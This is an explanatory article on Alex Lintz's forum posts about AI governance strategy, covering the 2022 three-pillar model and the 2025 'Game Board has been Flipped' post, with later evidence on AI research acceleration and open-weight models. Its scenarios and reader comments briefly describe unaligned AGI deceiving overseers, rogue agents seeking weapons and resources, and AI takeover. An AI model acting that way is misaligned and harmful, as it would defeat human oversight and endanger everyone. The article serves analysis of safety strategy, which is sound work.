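# Alex Lintz on AI governance strategy: the forum posts after 2021

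## What has Alex Lintz written about AI governance strategy after 2021?

Alex Lintz is an AI governance researcher who writes for people worried that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. AI governance covers the laws, policies, agreements and company decisions that shape how people build and use AI. Lintz's writing on it is mostly about strategy, meaning what people who share this worry should spend their time on. Most of the argument is in two posts. The first, from 2022, is a model of what would have to go right for humanity to avoid an AI catastrophe. The second, *The Game Board has been Flipped* (Lintz, 2025), argues that the events of a few months made many existing governance strategies obsolete.

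Lintz has a bachelor's degree in international affairs from George Washington University and a master's in economics from the University of Zurich. According to the profile page *Alex Lintz* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Lintz is an IAPS affiliate, co-founded the AI Safety Communications Centre and also does independent research. Lintz previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and ran AI safety workshops. On Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, Lintz describes the work as AI governance research and starting related projects. The Manifund account also shows a grant of $38,952 for work on AI safety communications strategy and for a career transition. Lintz's 2025 advice on what people should do also puts communications work first.

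### Where the posts appeared

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong grew out of a community interested in human reasoning, and much of the early argument about dangerous AI took place there. Unlike in a journal, authors on both sites publish when they like, and criticism comes afterwards in the comments.

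A post's karma is the total of readers' up and down votes, with established users' votes counting for more, so the 2025 post's 399 points on the EA Forum don't correspond to 399 people. The score is still high. Two posts that linked to it the following month got 82 and 46 on LessWrong, and the second got only 20 on the EA Forum. Karma reflects what regular readers liked or thought deserved attention. It is weak evidence that a post is right, particularly when many of those readers already half believe its claims. One commenter made roughly this complaint about the 2025 post, telling Lintz "You're in an echo chamber." Lintz had already acknowledged in the post that groupthink was possible.

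### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most important kinds of work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in most important domains. Lintz treats their arrival as two events separated by an uncertain gap, perhaps months, perhaps years. In a footnote to *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz describes a scenario in which AI can do research at a human level in 2027 but nothing truly transformative arrives until 2029. The length of the gap matters for strategy because an election can change who runs the US government within two years, but almost certainly not within two months. The possibility of a longer gap is one reason Lintz thinks the Democrats could still matter.

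Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI, and Lintz calls them short when they are under about five years. Estimates quoted side by side are often for different events. In one paragraph, Lintz cites two company heads who expected AGI within three years, prediction markets with a median around 2030, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate for when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated was six to eight years away. These forecasts are related, but an AI could do most remote jobs and still not meet some people's definition of AGI.

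One reader of the post used a much more demanding definition of AGI, as something capable of killing everyone, whether or not it had done so yet. The reader thought a lesser system, good at stereotyped tasks with quick and clear feedback, could probably replace five or ten million workers, but not 500 million. People using these two definitions could agree on every fact about the technology and still give dates for AGI that are years apart.

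Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Lintz's central fear in his posts is that someone will build a very capable system that pursues something else. "Labs" are the companies that develop the most capable models.

Lintz addressed the 2022 post to longtermists, people who think that effects on the far future should strongly influence what we do now. By 2025 Lintz thought people no longer needed that philosophy to work against the risk from AGI, because if AGI might arrive within a few years, doing so takes "only a sense of self-preservation."

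### The posts themselves

- *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (second half of 2022, LessWrong and the EA Forum). Lintz argues that humanity needs enough combined success in technical alignment, in decisions about whether to deploy AI systems, and in coordination between those who could deploy them. A strategy aimed at only one of these will probably fail.
- *The Game Board has been Flipped* (28 January 2025, LessWrong and the EA Forum). Lintz goes through seven recent developments, from shorter timelines to Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and argues that they should make people reconsider what they are working on. A more speculative list of priorities follows.

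Lintz presents both posts as unfinished. The 2022 model grew out of a conversation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. Lintz calls the model a "thinking tool" that might break down under scrutiny. The 2025 post followed a workshop Lintz hosted on the same topic. Lintz wanted to publish it quickly and expected many of the views in it to change.

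Lintz has also mentioned other work on strategy. In a reply to a reader some time after the 2022 post, Lintz reported moving toward the reader's view and linked to a draft story of how AI might go wrong. Lintz still found the three-pillar model useful and thought about rewriting and extending it, "but probably not very soon." In the 2025 post, Lintz promises a later one with more detail on what to prioritize. It is unclear whether that follow-up appeared or whether the story got past the draft stage. A footnote in the 2025 post cites an "old write-up," which Lintz does not date, on how to trade off short timelines against long ones. The write-up supports one of the post's more consequential claims, that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could be enough to make that case a top priority.

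The rest is mostly comments. Lintz posts on the EA Forum as LintzA and has used that account to discuss topics including the chance that one vote in Pennsylvania decides a presidential election. Lintz's working figure was one in two million, but Lintz suspected it was too low. An older account, alintz, has comments on measuring happiness and on apps for anxiety.

### A field without agreed goals

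In July 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, published "A personal take on longtermist AI governance" on the EA Forum. It was one of several pieces from those years about a shortage of what people in the field called strategic clarity. They roughly agreed that they wanted the world to get through the arrival of very powerful AI without disaster, but they did not agree on which intermediate goals would help.

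An intermediate goal is something people could achieve in the next few years that would improve the odds of a good outcome later, such as a licensing law or a safety standard that the big developers adopt. It can be hard to tell even whether achieving one would help or hurt. A strict law in one country might make developers there more careful, but it might also let developers in countries with weaker rules take the lead.

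Not knowing which safeguard will hold is a reason to want several. This approach, called defense in depth, comes from military strategy and uses multiple redundant layers of protection, each of which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In a footnote, Muehlhauser lists seventeen kinds of safeguard for AI, including whistleblowing policies, practices from high-reliability organizations, tools for checking whether developers are using the other safeguards properly, and backup plans with automatic fail-safes for all of the above.

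Suppose three layers let a disaster through with probabilities of one in two, one in five and one in ten. If the layers fail independently, a disaster gets past all three one time in a hundred. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the total, to one in two hundred. So a planner should work on whichever layer is easiest to improve by a given proportion, even if it's already the strongest. But independence is a big assumption, because a developer that is careless about testing is probably careless about monitoring too, and then the real risk is higher than this calculation gives.

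Rethink Priorities, a research organization, ran a project on defense in depth against catastrophic AI failures and asked forum readers for as many layers as they could think of, speculative ones included. One reader offered four:

1. Have strong theoretical reasons to think that the method of building the system can't produce something motivated to take dangerous actions.
2. Inspect the system thoroughly before deployment.
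3. Run it where it is physically incapable of doing anything dangerous.
4. Watch its internals closely while it runs.

Lintz joined this discussion by reposting a list that another reader had written in answer to an earlier version of the question. That list focused more on government. Its pre-deployment measures were security clearances for staff, better cybersecurity at AI companies and clear rules on legal liability. Its post-deployment measures were shut-off switches, AIs that police other AIs, and systems to shut off the internet. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later took a defense-in-depth approach to the most advanced AI systems, and its acknowledgments credit Muehlhauser with suggesting the idea and sharing early notes.

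Lists like these are useful, but they don't rank their items, and a small field can't build every layer at once. Matthijs Maas, another AI governance researcher, worked on this problem in 2022. Maas described a field with few active researchers at a handful of institutions, where many didn't know what the others were working on or what assumptions that work relied on.

Maas distinguished three things that the field might lack. Strategic clarity is a sensible account of how one's work leads to a good outcome, detailed enough about the technology and the politics to yield a roadmap. Strategic consensus means that almost everyone has the same roadmap. Strategic coherence requires only that different groups' efforts don't catastrophically interfere with one another.

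Maas was not sure that the field needed consensus. Agreement would prevent some disputes, but a portfolio of clear, conflicting strategies might be acceptable or even preferable, as long as the groups did not interfere with each other. That seems reasonable when nobody knows how AI will develop, but interference is hard to avoid, as Lintz found in 2025. Lintz's post from that year urges people to court Republicans and also warns against alienating the left, which might return to power within a few years. Lintz admits to not knowing how to strike the balance and suggests that some people work on long-term change while others pursue near-term change. This is the kind of portfolio Maas described, and it works only if the public and politicians can tell the two groups apart.

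According to Maas, to reach clarity people need a detailed picture of the problem, including how AI is likely to develop, how it could go wrong and what governments are likely to do. They also need to know what options are open to them, and to have a "theory of victory," a story of what solving the problem would look like, so that they can choose between those options. Maas thought existing work had contributed to all of this without persuading a large part of the field, and set out to map the competing perspectives.

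Lintz's 2022 post fits into the same effort. Lintz refers readers to a table in which Maas sorted strategies by how tractable a person thinks technical work and governance work are, and offers the three pillars partly to describe where people disagree. In Maas's terms, the post outlines a theory of victory. Lintz gives a few examples of what people might need to do, such as getting the US government to take the risk seriously, but comments that "prioritization is hard!" and doesn't settle which to do first.

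In January 2025, Lintz listed the question "What are we pushing for?" among the bottlenecks to better public communication. Lintz still had no settled answer, either on which policies to aim for or on what to ask of the labs.

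## What must go right to avoid an AI catastrophe, on Lintz's 2022 model?

Lintz's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022) assumes that if anyone deploys an unaligned AGI, it will almost certainly kill everyone, because nobody will be able to stop it and it won't happen to develop values that make it want to let people live. Lintz doesn't argue for this in the post, and two of the three readers who commented questioned it. The assumption means that everything useful has to happen before deployment, so in the model, a government that is very good at hunting down rogue AI systems doesn't lower the risk.

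The starting idea came from the conversation with Nate Soares, though Lintz warns that the model has "warped into something perhaps significantly different" from what Soares intended. Soares's influence is clearest on the technical side, where Lintz says researchers have to be working on the right problem and refers readers to an essay by Soares that describes it.

### The three pillars

Technical alignment is the progress people make on building an AGI that won't kill everyone, and on telling whether they have succeeded. The deployment decisions pillar covers whether the organizations that could deploy AGI understand the risk and can hold a system back when they think it is unsafe. Coordination covers relations between those organizations, which may push them toward deploying too early or make it easier to wait. Lintz gives examples of three levels of success for each pillar, as points on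 a continuous scale.

| Pillar | Strong success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Someone solves alignment before anyone can deploy AGI. Everyone can use the solution, and it has no clear drawbacks. | Very talented people work on the right problem. They find a solution a few months or years after someone could first deploy AGI, and can tell that it works. | People ignore the problem or work on the wrong one. A solution might come decades after someone could first deploy AGI. |
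| Deployment decisions | Leaders understand the risks, can always tell a true solution from a false one, and never deploy when they shouldn't. | Everyone able to deploy AGI is fairly good at telling true solutions from false ones, listens to staff and adopts the latest tools for checking. | At least one actor would deploy an unsafe AGI, because they don't recognize the danger or don't care. |
| Coordination | Countries agree almost unanimously that deploying unaligned AGI would be disastrous, and control computing power so tightly that few actors can build it. | Decision-makers face no undue pressure to deploy, perhaps because labs cooperate or one lab has a strong lead. | Decision-makers face strong pressure to deploy unsafe AGI, or something blocks efforts to do the right thing. |

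Much of the trade-off between the pillars is about time. The technical pillar determines how long the world has to wait for a solution once AGI is possible, and the other two determine how long everyone is willing to wait. A pair of Lintz's scenarios shows this. In both, a few labs are clearly ahead, cooperate to some degree and want to align AGI before deploying it. In one, OpenAI finds a solution a year after the labs could have deployed, outsiders can verify it, and things go well. In the other, two years pass without a solution. China, worried about a world dominated by the US, starts a secret project, copies a leading lab's model and risks deploying it, but the model is unaligned and "humanity loses."

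### Adding up to 100

Lintz illustrates how the pillars combine by setting the bar for victory at 100 "pillar points." Humanity could reach it with 33, 33 and 34 points from the three pillars, or with 90 from technical alignment and 5 from each of the other two.

Progress on one pillar can also make it easier to gain points on another. Suppose researchers develop a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind, which Lintz values at 60 technical points. Anyone with the tools could see whether a system was aligned, so spreading knowledge of them would add another 60 points on deployment decisions without much extra effort. The total would then be 120 without any work on coordination. The 60 points for deployment decisions seem too high, because the tools would help a leader who couldn't recognize a dangerous system but not one who didn't care, and Lintz counts both as failures.

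Lintz also says that success generally requires at least minimal progress on every pillar. Even if someone found a cheap and easy way to align AGI, the leading developers would still have to adopt it. Simply adding up the scores doesn't account for this requirement. A score of 96-2-2 adds up to 100, but humanity might still fail because two points on coordination are too few. The 90-5-5 example implies that five points can be enough, but Lintz never says what the minimum is.

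The minimum affects what people should work on. If only the total counts, people should work wherever points are easiest to gain, and someone who finds international politics hopeless can ignore it. But if coordination needs five points and has two, no amount of technical work will help until somebody makes progress on coordination. Lintz thinks a necessary pillar may be worth working on even if progress is hard, but if all three are likely to reach the minimum anyway, it might make more sense to work where progress is easy. Without knowing the minimum, people can't tell which situation they are in.

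Lintz acknowledges most of this. The post ends with a list of questions for later work, including whether success can really be a sum, whether some pillars matter more than others, and whether "50% success" means anything. Lintz thinks the main problem is that the pillars are deeply interconnected. For example, leaders need technical progress to judge whether a proposed solution is real, and labs whose leaders worry about AGI are more likely to coordinate. In the LessWrong version, Lintz also warns that the model surely has flaws that would take more time to find.

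### Multiplying the odds

Lintz points out in a footnote that the three pillars' chances of success can't simply be multiplied together, because the pillars are correlated. A competent world that understands the risk is more likely to succeed on all of them. If each pillar has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is therefore higher than the 0.1% that multiplying would give.

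The difference can be large. If one possible world in ten is competent, and each pillar succeeds 70% of the time in competent worlds but only one time in thirty elsewhere, each pillar still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that all three succeed is about 3.4%, which is 34 times the 0.1% we would get by treating the pillars as independent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the competent worlds. If the pillars always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be the full 10%.

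Correlation weakens defense in depth, but here survival requires success on every pillar, so correlation is good news.

Correlation between the pillars helps if survival requires all three. But elsewhere in the post, Lintz says that strong success on one pillar largely removes the need for success on the others, where business as usual would probably be fine. If each pillar has a 10% chance of *strong* success and one is enough, the chance of at least one strong success is 27% when the pillars are independent. Correlation lowers that chance, to about 18% in the example above. Getting odds from this model therefore requires first defining "success", because three independent 10% chances can give 0.1% or 27% depending on the definition.

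### A false alarm and a fifty-year standoff

In one of Lintz's scenarios, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has a giant team working on alignment and is almost ready to deploy an aligned AGI. The lab then gets mistaken intelligence that Microsoft is very close to deploying its own AGI. DeepMind's chief executive reasons that DeepMind's system is more likely to turn out well than Microsoft's, and deploys it without being quite sure it's ready. Nobody can control the system, and it kills everyone.

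Given what the chief executive believed, this decision might have been sensible. Someone who thinks their own system has an 80% chance of being safe and their rival's has a 40% chance will want to deploy first. A reliable way for labs to check what their rivals had would have prevented the catastrophe. Lintz's definition of failure on deployment decisions also includes actors whom others merely *believe* to have a decent chance of being able to deploy unsafe AGI, because their expected behavior can lead other labs to cut corners.

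Lintz classifies this scenario as a failure of coordination, with partial success on the other two pillars. But by the post's definition it is also a failure of deployment decisions, since an actor chose to deploy an unsafe AGI. The same is true of every catastrophe in the post, because in this model someone always has to deploy the system that kills everyone. Deployment decisions seem to be the last step, which technical work and coordination make easier or harder to get right, rather than a separate contribution. The model can still be useful, but this makes it difficult to say how many points anyone has on deployment decisions alone.

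The standoff is the most hopeful of the scenarios in which technical work goes badly. The US and Chinese governments both treat AGI as an existential concern, and choose leaders for their national projects who can tell true solutions from false ones. They reach no real agreement, and barely anyone works on the right technical problem. Each country knows that releasing its AGI could destroy the world, and neither releases it. After fifty years of stalemate, people work out how to emulate human minds on computers. The emulated minds solve alignment, and the US deploys an aligned AGI.

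Lintz uses this example to show how very strong success on deployment decisions could make up for weakness elsewhere, but says such success is unlikely. Fifty years includes about twelve US presidential elections. If each had a 5% chance of electing a president willing to deploy regardless, the US would have only a 54% chance of avoiding such a president throughout, and something could also go wrong in China.

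In another scenario with this kind of ending, the US government dominates AI and can detect and attack anyone else who tries to build AGI. Then voters elect a president who thinks an AGI will be safe as long as its trainers are nice to it, and who orders the most submissive lab to build and deploy one. Lintz comments that powerful people in real life apparently hold this opinion. In yet another scenario, a responsible lab holds out for a decade before its leader gives in to public pressure.

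### What makes the problem harder or easier

Lintz expects success to be harder if AGI is ten years away than if it is fifty years away, because there would be less time to solve alignment, persuade labs and governments, or set up institutions for coordination. But if AGI is close, fewer actors would probably be able to build it, and they might be easier to influence.

The number of actors matters because a single bad decision is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of holding back when it should, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three labs but only 35% with ten. More actors also make coordination harder, though Lintz thinks technical work might go faster with many groups doing it.

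Interpretability means working out what is going on inside an AI system. If good interpretability turns out to be easy, researchers could solve alignment more easily, decision-makers could check whether a solution was real, and countries would probably find it easier to cooperate because there would be clear warning signs. Lintz mentions no offsetting downside, whereas having more time or fewer actors does have one.

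Lintz concludes that a strategy aimed at only one pillar probably won't be enough. Besides winning over the US government, people worried about AGI might need to have someone present when the leading labs make deployment decisions, and to search the world for exceptional safety researchers. Ideally they would have several redundant efforts on each pillar. This advice is for the movement as a whole, so an alignment researcher needn't also work on diplomacy, provided that somebody else does.

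Lintz also favors work that helps with several pillars at once, such as convincing machine learning researchers that safety matters. Some of those researchers will be important decision-makers, and a shared view among experts in different countries could make international cooperation easier.

People who accept the three pillars can still disagree about where to put their effort. According to Lintz, many technical researchers think alignment research is a much better use of effort, and that influencing labs or governments is too hard to be worth trying. Some governance people trust institutions to recognize the risk eventually, but worry that competition will still push actors into deploying. As Lintz understands the view at Soares's institute, all three pillars are very hard to achieve in practice but not terribly hard in principle, and a more competent world might achieve them. Lintz says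 this framing really helped explain why people there are so pessimistic.

### The comments

Lintz posted the model on 3 August 2022. All of the discussion took place on the EA Forum, where three readers commented.

One of them preferred to think in terms of an alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines as the additional cost of making an AI aligned rather than unaligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between reducing the tax and paying it. Technical work reduces it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align. Getting people to pay it means persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate, which correspond to Lintz's other two pillars.

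This framing handles the problem of minimums. Suppose an aligned AGI takes six months longer to build than an unaligned one. Humanity is safe if every lab is willing to accept a six-month delay. Researchers can help by cutting the delay to one month, so the pillars can still substitute for each other. But a lab that won't accept any delay will skip even a solution that adds very little, so some minimum willingness remains necessary. Comparing the size of the tax with labs' willingness to accept it represents both facts, which the 100-point sum can't do.

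The same reader suggested adding that, for a good future, people have to reach aligned AGI without a catastrophic war, accident or misuse of technology on the way, and then use it well. Lintz had also asked whether deploying aligned AGI really counts as total success. It may not, since an AGI that does what its developers intend could still be terrible if they intend something terrible. Lintz's success stories also end when one actor deploys an aligned AGI, which removes the danger only if that AGI keeps everyone else from deploying an unaligned one.

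Another reader asked what happens if people can keep the first one or two generations of AGI under control. This might be possible because people restrict what the systems can do, because interpretability catches most deception, or because capabilities increase very gradually. In that case, the measures that don't count in Lintz's model start to matter. The reader's suggestions included labs sharing tools and information about incidents, cybersecurity that keeps rogue AI agents away from weapons and resources, better defenses against bioweapons, and generally more capable governments.

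The author of the longest comment checked the model against Christiano's views, which Lintz had listed as follow-up work. Christiano agrees with the more pessimistic Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when an AI is capable of taking over. But Christiano thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. The commenter largely shared this view, and restated Lintz's background assumption as the claim that deploying an unaligned AGI means doom once it is capable of takeover.

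In this version, humanity still needs its 100 points, but not necessarily by the time the first AGI arrives. In the meantime, weaker systems can help with all three pillars. They can do alignment research, and demonstrations of misaligned behavior can convince leaders that the danger is real. Warning shots, which are visible incidents short of catastrophe, can push rivals to cooperate. Early AI could also make takeover harder, so that only a more capable system would be dangerous, or it could do damage that leaves people less able to respond. The deadline therefore depends partly on what people do with the earlier systems. Christiano thinks those systems could significantly delay the point of fatal danger, but not indefinitely.

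This seems like an improvement on the original model, although it makes prediction harder, as the commenter acknowledged. An AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at other AI research too, so it might bring the deadline closer while helping people prepare for it. Lintz, whose thinking had already moved somewhat in this direction, agreed that a danger level for capabilities could be an interesting addition.

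## Which developments led Lintz to call for a change of strategy in January 2025?

Lintz published *The Game Board has been Flipped* eight days after Donald Trump's second inauguration. The post lists seven developments from the preceding months:

- People in the field had come to expect AGI sooner.
- Trump had returned to the presidency.
- OpenAI's o1 model had shown that AI can give better answers by using more computing power on each one.
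- The Chinese company DeepSeek had built a comparable model at far lower cost.
- OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure, mostly data centers.
- Labs seemed likely to keep their best models to themselves for longer.
- The risk of catastrophe had largely dropped out of mainstream discussion of AI.

Trump's return and the lack of public debate mostly affected Lintz's views on whom to persuade, and how. The other five developments, which concern the technology and the industry, together cast doubt on any plan in which the US stays well ahead of China and uses its lead to be careful.

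### Shorter timelines

Much of Lintz's evidence for short timelines is that other people had shortened theirs. Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when remote jobs would be automated had moved at least five years closer since 2023. Nearly everyone Lintz knew of who had expected a long wait now expected AGI within about five years. Lintz also cited test results, such as the 25% that OpenAI's o3 model scored on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The score surprised Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, though Lintz noted some controversy about it.

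The prediction markets are weaker evidence for a *recent* change. According to a footnote, the Metaculus forecast was about 2040 until early 2023, then dropped to around 2033 and later to 2030. Lintz acknowledged that the markets hadn't moved dramatically in recent months. Someone who trusted them would have had good reason to rethink their plans well before January 2025.

The reader who complained of an echo chamber was responding to the claim about acquaintances, and thought the acquaintances didn't have very good reasons for their view. This seems a fair criticism of that piece of evidence. If ten friends all shorten their timelines after reading the same three forecasts, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the forecasts.

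By late 2026 there was better evidence than opinion on whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models.

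Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from these results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, less than a year away. Mowshowitz adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR's own team hadn't expected the substantial acceleration it found, which is some evidence against the echo chamber charge.

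But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't refute the same reader's point that AI could master such tasks and still be far from AGI. Epoch AI tested six models on work closer to ordinary office work, using 11 realistic tasks based on its staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's verdict on whether AI could automate it was "not yet."

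The company heads' three-year forecast runs until about January 2028 and Lintz's five-year forecast until January 2030, so neither has failed yet. The evidence for taking them seriously is much stronger now than when Lintz wrote.

### o1 and inference compute

Labs had mostly improved their models by training larger ones on more data. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and its answers improve when it works for longer. Lintz expected inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, to be key to reaching and surpassing human-level AI.

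This would let people with money buy better answers. OpenAI was already charging $200 a month for its top subscription, and Lintz thought funders might want to subsidize access for people working on alignment or governance.

It might also slow things down a little after AGI, because a lab can run fewer AI researchers at once if each needs more computing power. A lab that could run a million copies of a model giving quick answers could run only 100,000 if each copy used ten times as much computing power. Lintz suggested that tens or hundreds of thousands of top AI researchers might be at work, instead of millions.

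Lintz also thought a shortage of training data was unlikely to hold back progress on problems with clear answers, such as those in coding or mathematics. Developers can have a model attempt many such problems and reward the correct attempts. Lintz was less sure that this would work for writing quality, and thought long tasks remained unsolved.

Lintz was right to treat o1 as an important change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities have risen faster since labs added reasoning to their models in late 2024. There is less evidence of the slowdown. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. And the shortage of computing power seems to affect outsiders more than labs. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use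 their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than the public does.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 at far lower cost, although Lintz cautioned that it wasn't as cheap as it first seemed. DeepSeek also published most of its methods. Anyone with a solid base model could now turn it into an impressive reasoning model for very little extra money, so Lintz expected AI projects everywhere to improve.

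Lintz had last heard that the US was about two years ahead of China, but now put the gap at roughly 3 to 12 months. This was a guess, since American companies tend to keep their best models private. Lintz also noted that Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking might already be better than R1 on most measures that mattered.

Several different ways of training models to reason seemed to work about equally well, which suggested to Lintz that reaching AGI wouldn't take any brilliant insights. If so, no company or country can stay ahead for long through a better idea, because others can copy its results.

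The gap is still a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow daily until someone releases a better open model, so comparing models at release is fairer. At release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and R1 was 130 days behind.

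The size of the gap depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months with a slightly older model, down from six to ten months in earlier evaluations. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be a better guide to what the models can do, in which case three months is probably too low.

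In the same comparison, the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Lintz may therefore have been writing when open models looked most impressive, although Raschka's figures for R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are evidence against this.

Lintz thought developers might keep releasing open models by default, perhaps even until AGI, and admitted to not having "even begun to understand" the implications. Alignment researchers could use the models to speed up their work, but criminals could use them for cyberattacks, scams and bioweapons. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test that Epoch ran in 2026, in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

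In a reply on the EA Forum, Lintz suspected the Chinese government wouldn't let DeepSeek keep publishing its models, but admitted to having "no idea really." Nearly two years later, the leading open-weight models are still Chinese.

### Stargate and data center spending

OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $100 billion in 2025 and $500 billion over four years. Lintz stressed the word "intend" in a footnote because the companies had not yet secured the money. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data centers that year.

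One LessWrong reader thought DeepSeek would scare off this kind of investment and so *delay* AGI. The reader imagined a drug industry in which any company could copy a rival's new product and give it away, so investors would stop paying for research. OpenAI had already cut its prices, or given users more for the same money, twice since DeepSeek's release.

Another reader replied that, unlike the limited demand for a drug, demand for AI is elastic. If the price falls to a tenth and people use AI twenty times as much, total spending doubles. The first reader didn't believe that use would grow that much. This reader argued that people would clean their driveways with milk if it became ten times cheaper, but that they had barely noticed a tenfold fall in the price of AI. In this reader's opinion, frequent errors were holding AI back.

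The worry about investment was mistaken. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. The amount of new computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. The reader may still have been right that quality mattered more than price, because models also got much better, and the revenue figures don't separate the effects of quality and price.

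Lintz's inference from the Stargate spending has held up badly. Lintz thought that, to the extent that AGI mostly takes computing power, OpenAI might have a decisive advantage and labs like Anthropic looked a little less like true competitors. But in Raschka's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model in early December 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at ten times a year, compared with three to four times for OpenAI. Either the Stargate announcement was a poor guide to which company would have the most computing power, or computing power wasn't as decisive as Lintz thought it might be.

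### Models that stay inside the lab

Lintz's point about internal deployment was mostly a prediction that the public would see less and less of what labs were producing. Lintz gave several reasons. A lab might make more money by using its best model itself, for example to trade stocks. It might prefer to use scarce computing power to improve its models, particularly once they could help with the research. Investors were already supplying plenty of money, so labs had less need to release models to raise it. And as governments took more interest in the race, a lab whose AI was improving itself wouldn't want to alert its rivals.

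A LessWrong commenter asked whether delays between training and release had been getting longer so far, having thought they were steady or getting shorter. The commenter noted that Amodei had said Anthropic trained its Sonnet model 9 to 12 months earlier. Sonnet had two versions, released seven and three months before the comment, so Anthropic had held the model back for somewhere between two and nine months. OpenAI had taken about seven months to release GPT-4 after the main phase of its training. These figures are too vague to show a trend in either direction.

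The commenter also offered a better argument for Lintz's conclusion. If AI speeds up research, the gap between what labs have and what the public has will grow even if release delays stay the same. For example, if a lab always releases its models after six months and its research becomes twice as fast, those six months will contain as much progress as a year used to.

Something like this seems to have happened. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at the publicly released models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but not if they also include Anthropic's unreleased models.

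Lintz's prediction about secrecy was partly right. He had expected labs to hide the fact that AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, including this fact, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. As a result, outsiders know roughly what is happening but can't check it properly.

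They also find out late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November and covers Anthropic's models as of mid-July. The reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but they think it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of its new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could widen the gap between the lab and the public, for a reason Lintz didn't list. But Anthropic is also experimenting with a limit on internal use, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

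Lintz concluded that regulation shouldn't apply only when a company deploys a model publicly, because the most dangerous models might be in use inside the company long before that. One EA Forum commenter agreed, though they thought the previous year's evidence went against many of Lintz's other claims about internal deployment. Lintz also thought governments would have little ability to regulate the most advanced AI without whistleblowers and reporting requirements.

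Lintz thought fewer public releases would also make warning shots somewhat less likely, but conceded to the same commenter that open-weight models make them more likely.

### Why the US can't count on a lead

Lintz's argument about China brings most of these developments together:

1. The US probably can't stop China or Russia from stealing the trained parameters, or weights, of its models anytime soon. The technology isn't good enough, and enough security would be difficult and expensive.
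2. Even without theft, competitors can copy new methods quickly, as DeepSeek did with o1.
3. China will therefore probably be close behind when the US reaches AGI, and possibly when it reaches ASI.
4. So the US can't count on a lead large enough to gain a decisive advantage over China, or to slow down and work on safety.
5. If the US can't win the race and impose limits on everyone else, an international agreement matters far more than people had thought.

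Lintz wasn't sure whether recent events had made an agreement more or less likely. The argument is about how badly the world needs one, not whether it can get one.

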